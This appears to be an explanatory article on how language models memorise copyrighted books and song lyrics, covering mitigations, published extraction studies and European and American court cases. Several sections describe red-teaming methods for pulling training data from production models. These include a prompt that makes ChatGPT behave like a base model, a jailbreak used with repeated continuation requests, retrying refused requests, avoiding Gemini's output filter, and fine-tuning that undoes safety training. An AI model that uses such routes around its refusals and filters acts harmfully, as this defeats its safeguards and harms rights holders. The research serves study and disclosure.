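Differential privacy guarantees a limit on any one record's influence, but the noise it requires weakens the model, as it did in Rashid and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy from the start. Google found no detectable memorisation in the 50-token test, but judged the model only as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

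The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. VaultGemma's guarantee covers a stretch of 1,024 tokens, and a novel the length of the first Harry Potter book fills about 100 such stretches. If ε is 2 for one stretch, the simple limit for 100 is 200, which rules out practically nothing. Treating a whole book as one record would protect it properly but require more noise.

A developer can also leave the books out of the training data, as Microsoft did with Phi 4. Famous quotations will still get in from other sources. AI companies have also argued in court that they need copyrighted material to build competitive models.

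Other methods work on a model that has already been trained. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, looks for a general signature of memorised text in the weights and edits the weights to suppress that text, without needing a list of passages to remove. For an open-weight model, the important test is whether the text stays suppressed after fine-tuning, which has restored much other knowledge that developers had tried to remove.

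*Anchored Decoding* works during text generation and does not change the model's weights. It runs a second model, trained only on permissively licensed text, alongside the first and limits how far the first model's choices can depart from the second's over a whole answer. People who run an open-weight model themselves can switch this off, so the method is better suited to production models. Those models also need protection, because *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) extracted long passages of copyrighted books from four of them.

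## Near-verbatim books from four production models

Anyone who downloads Llama 3.1 70B can calculate how likely it is to reproduce a passage, and can control how it generates text. Customers of a production model can only exchange text with it, subject to the provider's safeguards. In *Extracting books from production language models* (January 2026), Ahmed Ahmed, A. Feder Cooper and two colleagues tried to extract whole books under these conditions from four models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They extracted 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude, nearly word for word, but only 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Newer models have since replaced all four.

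### Training data from ChatGPT in 2023

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, had already extracted training data from ChatGPT. They began with models that continue whatever text they receive, prompting them with short snippets from Wikipedia. Every model sometimes produced long passages from its training data. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct did so especially often. About 0.85% of its output tokens belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens that also appeared in public collections of web text.

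GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Nasr and colleagues tested as ChatGPT, leaked almost nothing when they tried a similar approach. Its chat format presents the user's text as one side of a conversation, so the model replies to the text instead of continuing it. Its training may also have taught it to decline such requests. The researchers then found a type of prompt that made the model stop acting as an assistant and write like a base model. Much of the output was nonsense, but a small share was training data, and they collected more than 10,000 different memorised passages for $200 in query fees. A tester who had tried only the first approach could easily have concluded that the memorised text was gone.

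OpenAI hadn't published its training data, so the team combined four public collections into nine terabytes of text and searched it for exact matches of at least 50 tokens. They also searched the web by hand for 494 outputs and found 150 of them, while the nine terabytes contained only 70.

The team checked 15,000 outputs for personal information such as email addresses and phone numbers, and 16.9% contained some that also appeared in the public collections. They told OpenAI about the problem in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. As far as they knew, the attack didn't work on any other production model they had tested.

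*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) later reported two attacks that undo a production model's chat and safety training. According to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, one used fine-tuning to turn the model back into one that simply continues text.

The 2023 attack did not let the attacker choose which text the model produced, and the longest passage was a little over 4,000 characters. Extracting a particular book is harder because the attacker needs tens of thousands of words from that book, in order.

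### What an attacker loses without the weights

The tests on Llama measured the probability of each passage directly, so they could detect memorised text that the model would almost never produce. With a production model, an attacker sees only the model's output, so text that the model has memorised but rarely produces will stay hidden.

The attacker also has little control over how the model chooses its words. Llama wrote out the whole Harry Potter book with beam search, but the four services didn't offer that method. The services didn't always behave consistently either. GPT-4.1 might refuse a request and later grant the same one.

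Safeguards can also prevent extraction. A model may refuse to continue a copyrighted book, and separate software may block the text if the model does continue. Gemini sometimes returned an empty answer with a link to a page about reciting copyrighted material. Every query also costs money. Because a provider can change or withdraw a model at any time, Ahmed and colleagues did all their experiments within about a month, from mid-August to mid-September 2025.

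### From the opening line to the rest of the book

The first stage tested whether a model would continue a book. The researchers supplied part of the opening, usually from the first sentence or two, and checked whether the model's answer roughly matched what came next. Gemini and Grok complied when asked, while Claude and GPT-4.1 required a known automated jailbreak.

If this worked, the researchers repeatedly asked the model to continue. They stopped when it refused or announced the end of the book, when the service returned an error, or when they reached a request limit. They supplied only the book's opening, so any later text in the output had to come from the model.

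### Near-verbatim recall

The output of such a run can be longer than the book itself and may mix real passages with invented ones. Ahmed and colleagues needed a measure that would tolerate a changed word here and there without counting common phrases as extraction. They define near-verbatim recall as

m / B,

where B is the number of words in the book and m is the number of those words that appear in long matching blocks of the output.

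A program finds the blocks by looking for runs of words that are identical in the book and the output and come in the same order. It joins runs separated by no more than two words and discards any result shorter than 20 words. Then it joins the remaining passages separated by no more than ten words and discards any result shorter than 100 words. The gaps must be of similar length in both texts, and the words inside them don't count towards m.

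In an invented example, a model's output matches a 1,000-word book in five runs of 60, 50, 40, 70 and 15 words. One changed word separates the first run from the second, and six changed words separate the second from the third. The last two runs are far from the others and from each other. The program first joins the runs of 60 and 50 into a block of 110 and discards the run of 15. It then adds the run of 40 to the block, making 150, and discards the run of 70. Near-verbatim recall is therefore 150 / 1,000, or 15%, although the output matched 235 words.

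The measure therefore leaves out some real extraction. It also misses passages that the model reproduces out of order, and counts a passage only once if the model repeats it.

### Results for Harry Potter and other books

The table shows one run per model on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost covers only the second stage.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block | Requests to continue | Cost |
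|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |

The researchers tried 11 books still in copyright in the United States, and most runs gave a recall of 10% or less. Only Claude produced nearly complete books, giving at least 94% of *Harry Potter*, *1984* and two public-domain books, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. The researchers had mostly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised well, so a random selection would probably have produced even lower figures.

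A low percentage can still be a lot of text. The 4.0% of *Harry Potter* extracted from GPT-4.1 was about 3,200 words, and the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, a much longer book, extracted from Grok was about 3,700.

GPT-4.1 scored low on *Harry Potter* because it refused to continue after the first chapter, so the score may understate how much of the book it had memorised. When the researchers started again at each chapter and retried refused requests, they recovered more text from several books. This took more effort and more of the original text, since they had to supply the first sentence of every chapter.

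To check for lucky guesses, the team included a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training. None of the models got past the first stage with it, so the control did not test how the measure would score a long output about an unfamiliar book. GPT-4.1's attempt at *A Game of Thrones* is reassuring on this point. It followed the plot and used the right characters, but in different wording, and scored exactly 0%.

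That zero doesn't show whether the output infringed copyright, because copyright can protect more than exact wording. The researchers noticed that all four models often reproduced characters, themes and plot elements in text that didn't count as extraction, but they didn't measure how often.

### Why the results don't rank the models

Ahmed and colleagues warn readers not to use these figures to rank the models by memorisation or safeguards. They looked for settings that worked well on each model, so the test conditions differed. Changing two settings greatly changed how much of *Harry Potter* they extracted from Gemini. They also didn't try the jailbreak on Gemini or Grok, and doing so might have changed the results. Most of the reported figures come from a single run, the best they had found for that book and model.

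Each figure is a lower bound on what someone could have extracted from that model at the time. Ranking the models fairly would require testing them all on many more books under the same conditions.

The researchers notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on 9 September 2025, and all except xAI acknowledged the message. By 29 November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface. When the 90-day waiting period ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. Withdrawing a model stops attacks on it, but its successor may have trained on the same books, and only a new test can show whether the successor leaks them.

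### Fine-tuning that brings the text back

If safety training only hides memorised books, fine-tuning might expose them again, just as it removes refusals. Xinyue Liu and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* by giving fine-tuned models plot summaries and asking them to write out the corresponding passages. As Cooper objects, their headline figure counts matches of only five words.

The length of the matching runs better shows how much text the models reproduced. When the researchers trained the models on one author and tested them on others, about 77% of the matching text was in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% was in runs of at least 50 words. The models matched 48.5% of a book on average, so the long runs made up roughly 3% of a book.

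The long runs covered much more of a few books. Fine-tuned GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words, and 43.6% each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. Before fine-tuning, its longest run in any of the 81 test books was 26 words. Neither coincidence nor the use of short matches can explain that difference.

To check for coincidental matches, the paper compares the test books with unrelated books and with text that the models wrote for those books. Both comparisons gave scores well below the main results. But neither shows how much a detailed summary of the right book steers a model towards that book's wording.

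Liu and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta had released it both before and after instruction training. On the five-word measure, the original model reproduced up to 92% of a book, with one run of 2,680 words. The instruction-trained version reproduced between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book. Fine-tuning that version on Haruki Murakami's novels raised the range to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The model can't have learned the text of other authors' books from Murakami's novels, so most of what it reproduced must have been in its weights already.

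A provider can't prevent this just by rejecting copyrighted fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain, recovered about as much of *The Handmaid's Tale* as fine-tuning on Murakami's. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories recovered very little. Liu and colleagues think this is because the models had seen Woolf's novels during pretraining, and training on familiar text reactivates other memorised text. But Woolf's prose is also much closer in style to a literary novel than the machine-written stories are, which could explain the difference too. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, but fine-tuning on newly written literary fiction would.

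Filters have an advantage here because fine-tuning changes the model but not the software that checks its output. Google's filter blocked some of the fine-tuned Gemini model's answers and named the book that each had quoted. Liu and colleagues infer that Google keeps copies of those books to compare with the output, though it might store only digital fingerprints of them. But Ahmed and colleagues found ways to avoid triggering the filter on the ordinary version of Gemini.

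### A German court finds copies in the weights

Extraction matters in court partly because it can show that a model contains a copy. On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case over the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, had brought the case. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* reports that users could get GPT-4 and GPT-4o to reproduce the lyrics almost exactly just by asking for them. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics.

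The judges held that the models' parameters contained unlawful copies, even if they stored the lyrics only as probabilities. Intellepedia's *When Chatbots Sing Songs AI Outputs and Copyright Liability* explains that the court accepted a comparison of the outputs with the original lyrics as proof of memorisation. The judges also rejected OpenAI's appeal to a European exception for text and data mining. Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* reports that they said the exception covers temporary analysis but not lasting copies in a model. The judges held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs.

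OpenAI has appealed, and there seems to be no decision yet. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) summarises OpenAI's argument that models learn statistical relationships and don't store copies that anyone can simply retrieve. Models do learn statistical relationships, but it doesn't follow that they store no retrievable copies. A model that has learned to give each next word of a book a very high probability can write out the book, as Llama 3.1 70B did. Experiments can't determine whether the law should call that a copy.

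The same Munich court took a similar view of Suno, a music generator, on 31 July 2026. It compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store a work imperfectly, and heard about research on extracting training data, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). Suno intends to appeal. Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno* contrasts the decision with Getty Images v. Stability AI, in which London's High Court found in November 2025 that an image generator did not store its training data. Liu and colleagues argue that evidence of copies in the weights might have changed that outcome.

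### The evidence missing in two American cases

In the United States, the main dispute is about fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts consider four factors, including how the use affects the market for the original work. In June 2025, judges in California ruled on two lawsuits by authors over the training of language models, Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta. Both judges found that the training was fair use, with limitations. According to Ahmed and colleagues, both judges also noted that the authors had no compelling evidence that the models could output substantial copies of their books.

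The extraction of nearly complete books from Claude came too late to be used in the Bartz case. It might not have helped the three authors who brought the case anyway, because the study didn't include any of their books, and memorisation varies so much between books that authors would need to test their own.

Anthropic still paid heavily in Bartz, because of the books it downloaded rather than what Claude memorised. The judge ruled that keeping a library of pirated books was not fair use, whatever the company did with them later. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) reports that the court approved a settlement of $1.5 billion on 20 July 2026. Anthropic had begun paying authors by late November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores* (2026), and the total should come to about $3,000 per book. One of the first to report a payment was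 the novelist Courtney Milan, whose *The Duchess War* was the only book published before 2020 that none of the four production models would continue.

Extraction could matter more in later cases, because a judge weighing market harm may ask how easily people can get the text. Liu and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, point to the litigation over Google's scanned books, which Google won partly because it kept the full texts secure. The US Copyright Office wrote in 2025 that effective limits on a model's output can help a developer's defence. If so, evidence that customers can get around those limits would weaken the defence.

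How strongly extraction points to lost sales depends on the attack. Few people will use a jailbreak and spend $120 to get a slightly faulty copy of *Harry Potter*, so the result for Claude is weak evidence of lost sales. Gemini is a harder case for the industry because it produced three quarters of the book for $2.44 without a jailbreak, though the researchers still had to write a program and adjust the settings. The Munich court relied less on lost sales because it treated the memorised text in the model as itself a copy. But it did rely on the fact that ordinary requests could retrieve the lyrics.

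Another American case may soon test these questions. Universal Music Group and other publishers sued Anthropic in 2023 over its use of song lyrics to train Claude. krone.at's *Anthropic* reports that the two sides argued over fair use at a hearing in California, where the publishers claimed that Claude could flood the market with competing lyrics. The judge didn't rule at the hearing.
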